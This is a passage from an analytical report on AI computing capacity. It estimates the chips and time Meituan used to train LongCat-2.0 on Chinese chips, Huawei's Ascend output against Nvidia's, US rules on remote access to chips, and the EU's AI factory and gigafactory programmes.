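Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume an MFU of 30%, the figure Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE. They also assume that the cluster made progress between 40% and 75% of the time. Their central estimate of 1.7 million chip-days fits a chip with a peak of about 380 trillion operations a second that made progress 60% of the time:

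380 trillion × 0.30 × 0.60 × 86,400 seconds = 5.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip per day

10²⁵ ÷ (5.9 × 10¹⁸) = 1.7 million chip-days

On 50,000 chips, that is about 33 days. It would be 27 days if the cluster made progress 75% of the time and 51 days if it made progress 40% of the time.

Meituan's statements support the central estimate. The company said that pre-training took a little over a month, 数智前线 reports. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) gives Meituan's release figures, which include a steady rate of more than a trillion tokens a day. At that rate, 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days.

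This agreement shows only that the chips averaged about 18% of their assumed peak over the whole run, which doesn't confirm the 30% MFU. They could have reached 30% and lost 40% of their time, or reached 20% and lost 10%. Meituan's figure of a trillion tokens a day describes steady running, so it probably leaves out the worst interruptions, which points to an MFU closer to 20%. If Meituan used 50,000 complete 910Cs, with two dies each, the average would be only about 9% of peak.

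Meituan could settle this by publishing its MFU, the exact length of the run, the number of failures and the time lost to them. It has published only relative improvements. Failures per day fell by more than 70%, and MFU rose by a factor of 1.5, which could mean MFU went from 12% to 18% or from 20% to 30%.

### Keeping 50,000 chips correct

Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* states that pre-training had no rollbacks and no irrecoverable loss spikes, meaning the model's error never jumped so badly that engineers had to return to an earlier copy. Nobody outside the company has verified this, but it would be impressive for such a large cluster.

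Long training runs risk silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. The chips combine their results at every step, so one wrong number can affect the whole model. Such errors are hard to spot because correct results also vary slightly when chips add numbers in a different order.

Meituan's solution was to run operations in a fixed order, so that repeating a calculation gives exactly the same bits and any difference indicates a fault. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes this method for the company's previous large model, which had 560 billion parameters. Meituan trained that model on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, using tens of thousands of accelerators that it did not name.

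To fix the order, Meituan had to write new kernels for attention, the experts and other steps. 数智前线 notes that developers on Nvidia's chips can usually get such kernels ready-made. Meituan also designed the model around the chips' limited speed and memory. It put 135 billion of the parameters in a table of common token sequences, where the chip can look up a pattern instead of calculating it. The model's attention method reads more of its data from consecutive places in memory. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Meituan divided the training work among the chips in six ways, and its network design raised throughput by roughly 30%.

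### How good is LongCat-2.0?

By Meituan's own results, LongCat-2.0 performs close to some leading models of early 2026. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 88.9, below all five rivals in Meituan's comparison, which scored between 91.3 and 94.3. Meituan took many of the rivals' scores from reports by their developers, so the test conditions may have differed.

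Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report less favorable results from independent tests, which place LongCat-2.0 near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Those models are competent but well below the best. The chips aren't necessarily the reason, since a model's quality also depends on its data, design and post-training. LongCat-2.0 shows that a company other than Huawei can finish a very large training run on Chinese chips, but not that anyone can train a leading model on them.

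### Eight to ten Ascends for one GB300

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that matching one Nvidia GB300 takes about three Ascend 950DTs for serving and eight to ten Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs for training.

Part of the gap exists because a GB300 can do about five times as much arithmetic as a 950DT in the same number format. The rest comes from the share of that speed that goes into useful work. If Nvidia's chips reach an MFU of 40% and lose 10% of their time, they use 36% of their peak speed overall. If Ascends reach an MFU of 30% and lose 25% to 40% of their time, they use 18% to 22.5%. Under these assumptions, a GB300 does eight to ten times as much useful work as a 950DT.

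Replacing one B300, which costs around $40,000, would take eight to ten 950DTs. At the September price of about $37,000 each, those would cost $300,000 to $370,000. Even at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumed, they would cost four to five times as much as the B300. Chinese chips are therefore much further from competing on cost in training than in serving.

A company that can't buy Nvidia's chips may still find the cost acceptable. If Meituan used 50,000 910Cs at the reported price of about $16,400 each, the chips cost about $820 million. If they last four years, 33 days of use would account for only about $19 million of that. Getting 50,000 chips and keeping them working together is a harder problem than the cost.

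Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a better guide to what a stronger model would need. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 35 trillion tokens, as for LongCat-2.0. They estimate about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the simple formula gives. A run of that size would take:

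| Chips | Time |
|---|---|
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | 90 days |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 49 days |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | 30 days |
| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | about 5 days |

The 49-day estimate could range from 33 to 146 days, depending on MFU and time lost to failures. At 49 days, each 950DT would do about 113 trillion useful operations a second, only 11% of its 8-bit peak. A lab that trains mostly in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does, might finish sooner. But Nvidia's chips would also run faster in that format, so their relative speed might not change much.

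### The final run is a small part of the work

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final pre-training run may use a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model. Researchers first train many smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of data, and some of these experiments fail. After the final pre-training run, they train the model further to handle longer texts, follow instructions and solve problems.

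If the final training run uses a fifth of the total compute, a K3-scale programme needs about 12 million 950DT chip-days. That would take 50,000 chips eight months, while the same number of GB300s would take less than a month. The delay matters most for early experiments, because researchers often need the results of one to choose the next.

Small experiments and fine-tuning don't need one huge cluster, so a developer could run them on chips from other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, and save its Huawei Ascends for the final training run. But it can't easily combine different companies' chips in one training job, because the chips use different number formats and communication software.

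### Which stages run on Chinese chips

A company that says it trained a model on Chinese chips may have done only part of the training on them. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens, is the most demanding stage. Continued pre-training and fine-tuning use the same kind of calculation on much less text. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of decoding, so it suits the Ascend better than the other stages do.

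| Model | Chinese chips | Work done on them |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascends | All stages |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | Over 50,000, probably Ascends | All stages, and serving |
| iFlytek's Spark models | Ascends | Training |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 | Baidu's own Kunlun chips | Training |
| RoboBrain 2.5, a robotics model | About 1,000 from Moore Threads | All stages |
| DeepSeek V4 | Ascends | Serving, and possibly some training |
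| The Shenzhen team's version of V4 Pro | Ascend 910Cs | Continued pre-training and fine-tuning |

ERNIE 5.1 is important because Baidu trained it on chips that don't come from Huawei. RoboBrain 2.5 was trained on a third company's chips, but it has only 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of whether those chips can train a model at the scale of LongCat-2.0. Cambricon's chips seem to be further behind in training. A large internet company that buys them told 数智前线 that it uses them only for serving.

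Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but Huawei did not specify in its statement which stage of training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that the 16,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly had could handle its serving and much of its post-training. They find no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them, and think that both DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

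iFlytek is preparing for larger models. By June 2026, the first three phases of its second Ascend cluster were in commercial use. iFlytek plans to expand the cluster to about 30,000 chips and use it for mixture-of-experts models with over a trillion parameters.

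## China's output of chips and data centres

Huawei will probably make only about 320,000 Ascend 950DT chips in 2026, according to a production model that Epoch AI published in September. DeepSeek reportedly wants 160,000 of them for Inner Mongolia, which would take half of that output.

The same model puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips, which are on average six to seven times as fast as Huawei's. Huawei's chips therefore provide less than 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

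### Counting chips by their memory

Epoch AI bases its estimate on memory because that is Huawei's scarcest input. Each type of Ascend chip needs a different kind of memory, so Epoch counts the sources separately. CXMT is China's largest memory maker, and XMC is a smaller one.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory similar to LPDDR, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |
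| Foreign HBM from a stockpile | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US controls on it took effect. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them:

13 million × 0.8 × 16 GB = 166 million GB

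Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 needed about 122 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including a fifth lost to faulty packaging. That would leave about 45 million gigabytes in the stockpile, enough for 280,000 910C chips with 128 gigabytes each, after similar losses. Huawei also used some smuggled HBM in 2025, so the stockpile has enough left for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

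The next step converts chips into H100-equivalents. A 950 of either type has about 0.51 times the peak speed of an H100, and a 910C about 0.76 times:

1,070,000 × 0.51 + 430,000 × 0.76 = 870,000

Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's yearly output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the top of Epoch's range, Huawei's output is 6% of Nvidia's. Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, more than twice the median estimate for Huawei's full year.

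With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make only the 240,000 950DTs in the third row, or roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects this share to stay around 1% through 2028. The share excludes the 950PR, whose slower memory probably also comes from China. Including the 950PR would raise the 2026 share to about 2.2%, but most of those chips would be suited mainly to prefill.

### Why SMIC and CXMT can't just make more

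SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of the logic dies for the Ascend 950. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it uses older ones and exposes the same layer several times to print fine patterns. This is slower and more expensive, and each extra step can introduce faults. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030.

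A less reliable factory is particularly bad at making large chips, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone-chip dies work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. By the same formula, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, and about 35% of the 950's smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many working dies per wafer for the 950 as for the 910C. These yields are illustrative, since SMIC doesn't publish its own.

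Huawei avoided much of this problem in 2025 because TSMC had made many of the 910C's dies. Huawei had bought roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024, despite US controls.

For HBM, CXMT has to make memory dies and stack them accurately, which it has only recently begun to do in volume. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and will start 30,000 a month a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Turning a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about five months, so most of the 2026 increase won't show up in chips until 2027. Epoch AI cut its estimate of Huawei's all-Chinese output for 2026 by a factor of four to account for the delay and the gradual increase.

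CXMT probably can't yet mass-produce the tallest stacks either. Epoch AI therefore assumes that 950DTs shipped in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144. These chips would be just as fast, but each could hold less of a model and its KV cache.

### The gap in 2028 and 2030

More memory will help Huawei, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so its lead in total arithmetic is nearly 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory should shrink to about 11 times, but its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, for a total lead of roughly 100 times. Huawei would then need better chips as well as more memory to catch up.

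Smuggling on a huge scale wouldn't close that gap. In a scenario that Epoch AI considers but calls implausible, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's.

In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 12–18% of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably have grown by 2030. This forecast is much rougher than the others because it depends on an Ascend chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

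### How far to trust these numbers

Huawei's output is a larger share of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth than by peak arithmetic. The chips it can make with Chinese HBM come to 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028 by bandwidth, compared with roughly 0.5% and 1% by arithmetic. All 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 come to nearly 6% by bandwidth. Bandwidth is the better measure for decode, so China is less far behind in serving models than the 4% figure indicates, though still a long way behind.

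Much of the model relies on analysts' estimates. SemiAnalysis supplied the wafer figures for Huawei's suppliers and Nvidia's. Epoch AI based its smuggling estimate on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, which it converted into memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI describes this estimate as highly speculative, but removing the 80,000 chips it adds would lower the model's figure for Huawei's 2026 output by only about 5%. The 750,000 950PRs matter more, and Epoch AI took that number from a report of Huawei's shipping plan. It thinks CXMT made enough memory for several hundred thousand of the chips.

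Other estimates of Huawei's output vary by about a factor of two. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches the model. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, gives a plan for up to 1.6 million dies. That would be enough for only 800,000 910C or 950 chips, since each contains two computing dies.

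Huawei's revenue forecast also suggests that 1.5 million is more likely to be too high than too low. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At the 950PR's reported price of $11,900, the lowest of the three, that would be about a million chips. This doesn't refute the model, because Huawei may have sold many of the chips before prices rose, and it keeps some for its own data centres.

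*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts Huawei's output of computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Doubling or halving Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would still leave Huawei between 2% and 8%.

### Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Alibaba

Huawei's Chinese competitors include Cambricon, Biren, Alibaba and Baidu, whose chip company is called Kunlunxin. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip production, measured in computing power. If that share holds in 2026, other Chinese designers would add about 220,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the national total to 1.1 million, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output.

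Growth at the other companies doesn't simply add to Huawei's, because they all compete for the same scarce HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as the others expand. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, which cites forecasts by J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis, names limited HBM and factory capacity as the main obstacles for both Cambricon and Huawei.

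China's chip designers give Chinese buyers a choice of vendor, and Baidu has trained a large model on its own chips. But each designer has its own software, so a country with five kinds of chip, all scarce, has to tune its models separately for each one.

### Horinger seen from above

Satellite photographs provide a separate check on how many Ascends are in use. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to study Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They measured the cooling equipment on the buildings to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI chips need, enough for 286 megawatts of computers in total. Vapour above a cooling tower and coloured traces left by moving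 fans suggested that three of the four were running.

Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips Huawei would have installed, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has around 7% as much computing capacity as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. At the top of the range it would have 12%. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

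Horinger is growing, but not quickly enough to catch up. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Date | Buildings running | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 4 | 104,000 |
| Early 2028 (estimate) | 5 | 141,000 |

DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs would also come to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye looked for larger sites across China's main data-centre regions and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

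### Empty racks and distant hubs

China has a lot of computing capacity outside these large sites. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official total of 788 exaflops of 16-bit AI computing in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. Horinger had 19,000 H100-equivalents at the time, or about 2% of that total.

Much of the rest was underused. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many data centres in China's western regions were running at only 20–30% of capacity. Local governments had encouraged companies to build them before there was enough demand, often where land and power were cheap but customers were few. This followed a national policy, "East Data, West Compute", under which western data centres do computing for the big eastern cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* lists eight official hubs and gives their main disadvantages as distance from customers and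 a lack of skilled staff.

Idle chips in one place don't necessarily relieve a shortage in another. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. A chatbot user would hardly notice this delay, but chips training one model have to exchange data constantly and would spend most of their time waiting. Ten distant sites with 1,000 chips each therefore can't replace a single cluster of 10,000 for training one model, particularly if the sites use different companies' chips. They can still serve smaller models or run separate experiments.

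The government has responded by planning a national network that would combine public and private clouds, so that customers could find and rent spare capacity. The network should help with serving models, but it can't turn scattered sites into a good training cluster.

The figures from 2025 are probably out of date, because demand has grown so much since then. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that companies have booked the whole first phase of a very large campus in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, but it also mentions continuing doubts about remote, government-led projects. In the Horinger area, about 76% of racks are occupied. Epoch AI uses this figure to estimate that the three running buildings at the campus there draw 170 megawatts, which is less than their cooling would allow. The share of capacity in use may be even lower than 76%, because an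 occupied rack can do very little work.

### Subsidies, cheap power and rules for domestic chips

The Chinese government supports domestic chips partly by restricting the use of foreign ones. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. This guarantees Huawei and its Chinese competitors some customers, but some data centres may have to wait for Chinese chips when they could otherwise have bought foreign ones.

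Some provinces, including Inner Mongolia, were also offering to cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, according to a Financial Times report from the same month. Technology companies had complained that these chips used more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

Halving the price of electricity would lower the combined cost of buying and powering a 910C by only 8%. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply that each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the other computing equipment. At six cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs 9 cents an hour, compared with 47 cents an hour for the chip itself if it is bought for $16,400 and used for four years. The discount makes an inefficient chip somewhat more attractive but doesn't increase the supply of chips.

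China has plenty of electricity and builds quickly. Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops by August 2026, according to *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (闫, 2026). If Huawei had enough chips for a 910C site as large as Colossus 2, it could probably find the roughly 2.4 gigawatts of electricity the site's computers would need.

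### Renting Nvidia's chips abroad

Chinese companies have made up for part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. This was legal because the United States controlled exports of the chips but not their use over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

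A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, greatly narrows this exception. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

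The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. It also equals about 220 B300s, or about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A company could serve a model on 220 B300s, but a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take three years on them, compared with about five days on 50,000 GB300s.

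Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among connected sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they share resources as a single system. The rule also applies when an operator starts serving a Chinese customer with chips it already has. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

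Another part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The remote-access limits also exempt recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so some Chinese companies can keep part of their overseas capacity.

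Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power China rents from them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that researchers have reasonable estimates of the chips China makes and imports, but not of what it rents. Counts of chips inside China leave out this rented computing power, so they understate what its AI companies can use.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to rented computing overseas. Moonshot evidently doesn't expect to get enough suitable chips in China. Part of the problem may be software and speed, since replacing one GB300 in training takes eight to ten Ascends. But supply would be a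 problem even with perfect software, because if DeepSeek gets 160,000 of the 950DTs made in 2026, all other customers in China will have to share the remaining 160,000.

### Do export controls delay a Chinese substitute or hasten it?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Their dispute is partly about fairness and security, but it also concerns the factual question of whether the controls hold China's chip industry back or give it the customers it needs to grow.

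Supporters of the export controls can point out that Huawei lacks HBM and advanced lithography, both of which the United States restricts. McGuire makes this argument for keeping the controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, partly because it thought Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. If Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's and falling, that reason was mistaken, and the H200s would have given China computing power it couldn't produce itself.

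Supporters of the controls also care more about China's total computing power than about whether its chip industry becomes independent. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the controls are about advanced AI rather than semiconductors themselves. On this view, they can succeed even if they lead China to build its own chips, as long as it has far less computing power than the United States in the years that matter most.

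Opponents reply that the controls have removed Huawei's strongest competitor from its home market. Chinese developers who can't rely on Nvidia have a reason to fix Huawei's software, and DeepSeek has already published kernels that make Ascends much more useful. Epoch AI, though sceptical that Huawei can catch up this decade, thinks more customers could lead to better software, which would in turn attract more customers. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese companies have largely overcome the US restrictions, but the executive has an obvious interest in saying so, and the production figures don't support the claim.

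The controls have also missed some of their targets. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* points out that US officials underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips, and didn't expect SMIC to make the 7-nanometre phone processor that appeared in 2023. Huawei now plans to stack logic dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the dies, and China's share of a leading Dutch supplier's sales rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. But the first Ascend chip with stacked logic isn't due until 2030.

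Both sides may be right about different controls. Banning sales of finished Nvidia chips gives Huawei more customers, but banning sales of HBM and lithography machines limits how many chips it can make for them. The second effect seems much stronger now. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so extra customers mostly raise its prices, as they did in September. Higher prices also help pay for new factories and better chips, which could matter a great deal by 2030. The remote-access rule will have the same mixed effect, because it gives Moonshot a strong reason to adapt its software to Ascends while Huawei has very few to sell.

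## The European Union's AI factories and gigafactories

European companies can buy the American chips that the US government keeps from China. Europe is short of AI computing power for other reasons, mainly money, customers and time.

The European Union has two programmes with similar names. AI factories are centres built around public supercomputers, where researchers and small companies can get computing time and technical help. Gigafactories would be much larger commercial data centres. Private consortia would build and run them, and governments would be among their customers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments, runs both programmes.

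### What is open and what is planned

The AI factories began with a 2024 call for proposals, for which the EU set aside close to €1 billion, according to EUbusiness. By June 2026 there were 19 of them in 16 countries, along with 13 smaller branches called antennas, and total investment had reached €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). The gigafactories are at a much earlier stage.

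| Stage | AI factories | Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 sites | Up to seven sites |
| Financed | €2.6 billion | €1 billion from the EU for the first phase, which governments must match; most of the rest is not secured |
| Chips delivered | At the operating supercomputers; others are on order | None |
| Powered | The operating supercomputers | None |
| Open to users | The operating supercomputers, through calls for applications | None before about mid-2028 |

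Even official counts can mix up these stages. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) listed the French machine Alice Recoque among 12 supercomputers already deployed. In November, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gave its arrival date as 2027. LISA, an upgrade to Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, did start running in 2026.

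### JUPITER

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is the AI factories' most powerful machine. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts it at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. JUPITER uses Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU of the H100's generation with an ordinary processor, so it also has about 24,000 chips.

In November 2026 JUPITER was fifth on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The list ranks machines on a test of very precise arithmetic that AI models don't need, and many companies never submit their AI clusters, so JUPITER ranks much lower in AI. It has about 30% as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site and 2% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2.

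JUPITER is still big enough to train a large model. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about 10²⁵ operations. Suppose each of JUPITER's chips has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaches a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 40% and loses 10% of its time to failures:

24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 0.90 × 86,400 seconds = 7.5 × 10²³ operations a day

At that rate the run would take about 13 days. A run the size of Kimi K3's would take about a month.

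But no single team has JUPITER to itself, because researchers, companies and public bodies from all over Europe apply for time on EuroHPC's machines. A project with a tenth of JUPITER would need four and a half months for a run like LongCat-2.0's. If the final run is a fifth of the computation needed to develop a model, the whole project would take almost two years. JUPITER can therefore support a lot of research and many smaller models, but a developer trying to keep up with the leading laboratories would need a far larger share than EuroHPC could reasonably give one applicant.

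### What the EU is offering for gigafactories

EuroHPC JU published the gigafactory call on 30 July 2026. It wants four medium-sized sites and three large ones, each built in two phases. These are the main terms for each site:

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
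| EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which could bring public money for all seven sites to €10 billion, the figure in most headlines. Only €2 billion of that is for the first phase. The other €8 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and on governments matching the EU's share.

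The EU won't pay to build the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU estimates that each one needs at least €4–5 billion, which its consortium has to raise itself. Once a site opens, the EU and national governments will buy computing time there for five years. Most of what they buy will be managed services, such as ready-made environments for developing models and access to models already running on the site. Public administrations and small companies without AI engineers could use those models directly.

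The EU will also pay at most 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, so a consortium that builds only the minimum probably can't get the full amount. In EuroHPC's conversion table, one of AMD's new MI455X chips counts as 6.8 H100s, so the first phase of a large site needs about 5,900 of them. At the reported price of roughly $73,000 each, they would cost $430 million. If storage and networking added 50%, the total would be about $645 million (€565 million). The EU's 17% share would be €96 million, less than half of the €200 million on offer.

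### How big is 100,000 chips?

McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, describes sites with at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips each. The real requirement is much smaller. It applies only to the three large sites, and EuroHPC JU counts H100-equivalents instead of actual chips. Each chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack counts as 7.26 of them:

100,000 ÷ 7.26 = 13,800 chips, or about 190 racks

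The first phase of a medium site would need only 48 racks.

At full size, the seven sites together would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is 25 times as many as JUPITER and about half the capacity that Colossus 2 has now. That would be a very large increase for European public users, but Nvidia will probably ship that much computing power about every ten days in 2026. EuroHPC's H100-equivalent differs somewhat from Epoch AI's. For instance, EuroHPC counts Google's Ironwood as 3.34 H100s, while Epoch AI counts it as 2.3.

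EuroHPC requires at least 75,000 of a project's H100-equivalents to be at one site, which avoids China's problem with scattered data centres. But public users may not get a large block of chips when they need one, because the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide an undivided allocation for exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a foundation model.

### Missing bids and moving deadlines

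The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and an informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* gave February 2026 as the earliest date for the official call, which came out in July 2026.

Bidders originally had until 12 November. In October the deadline moved to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies tend to submit large tenders at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for large sites. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some governments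 needed more time to complete their budget procedures.

The need for national money is a serious obstacle because a site can't receive EU funds without it. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists 18 countries that had agreed to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC. The participating countries are the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland for medium sites, and Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain for large ones. Lockwood reports that Romania also has a consortium, but the country wasn't among the 18.

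Spain and Portugal pledged €200 million for the first phase of their gigafactory project, the minimum national share for one large site, but in late October they still had no agreement on the project, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). Spain had also secured €50 million for the second phase, but drawing the maximum €800 million from the EU in that phase would require €800 million of national money.

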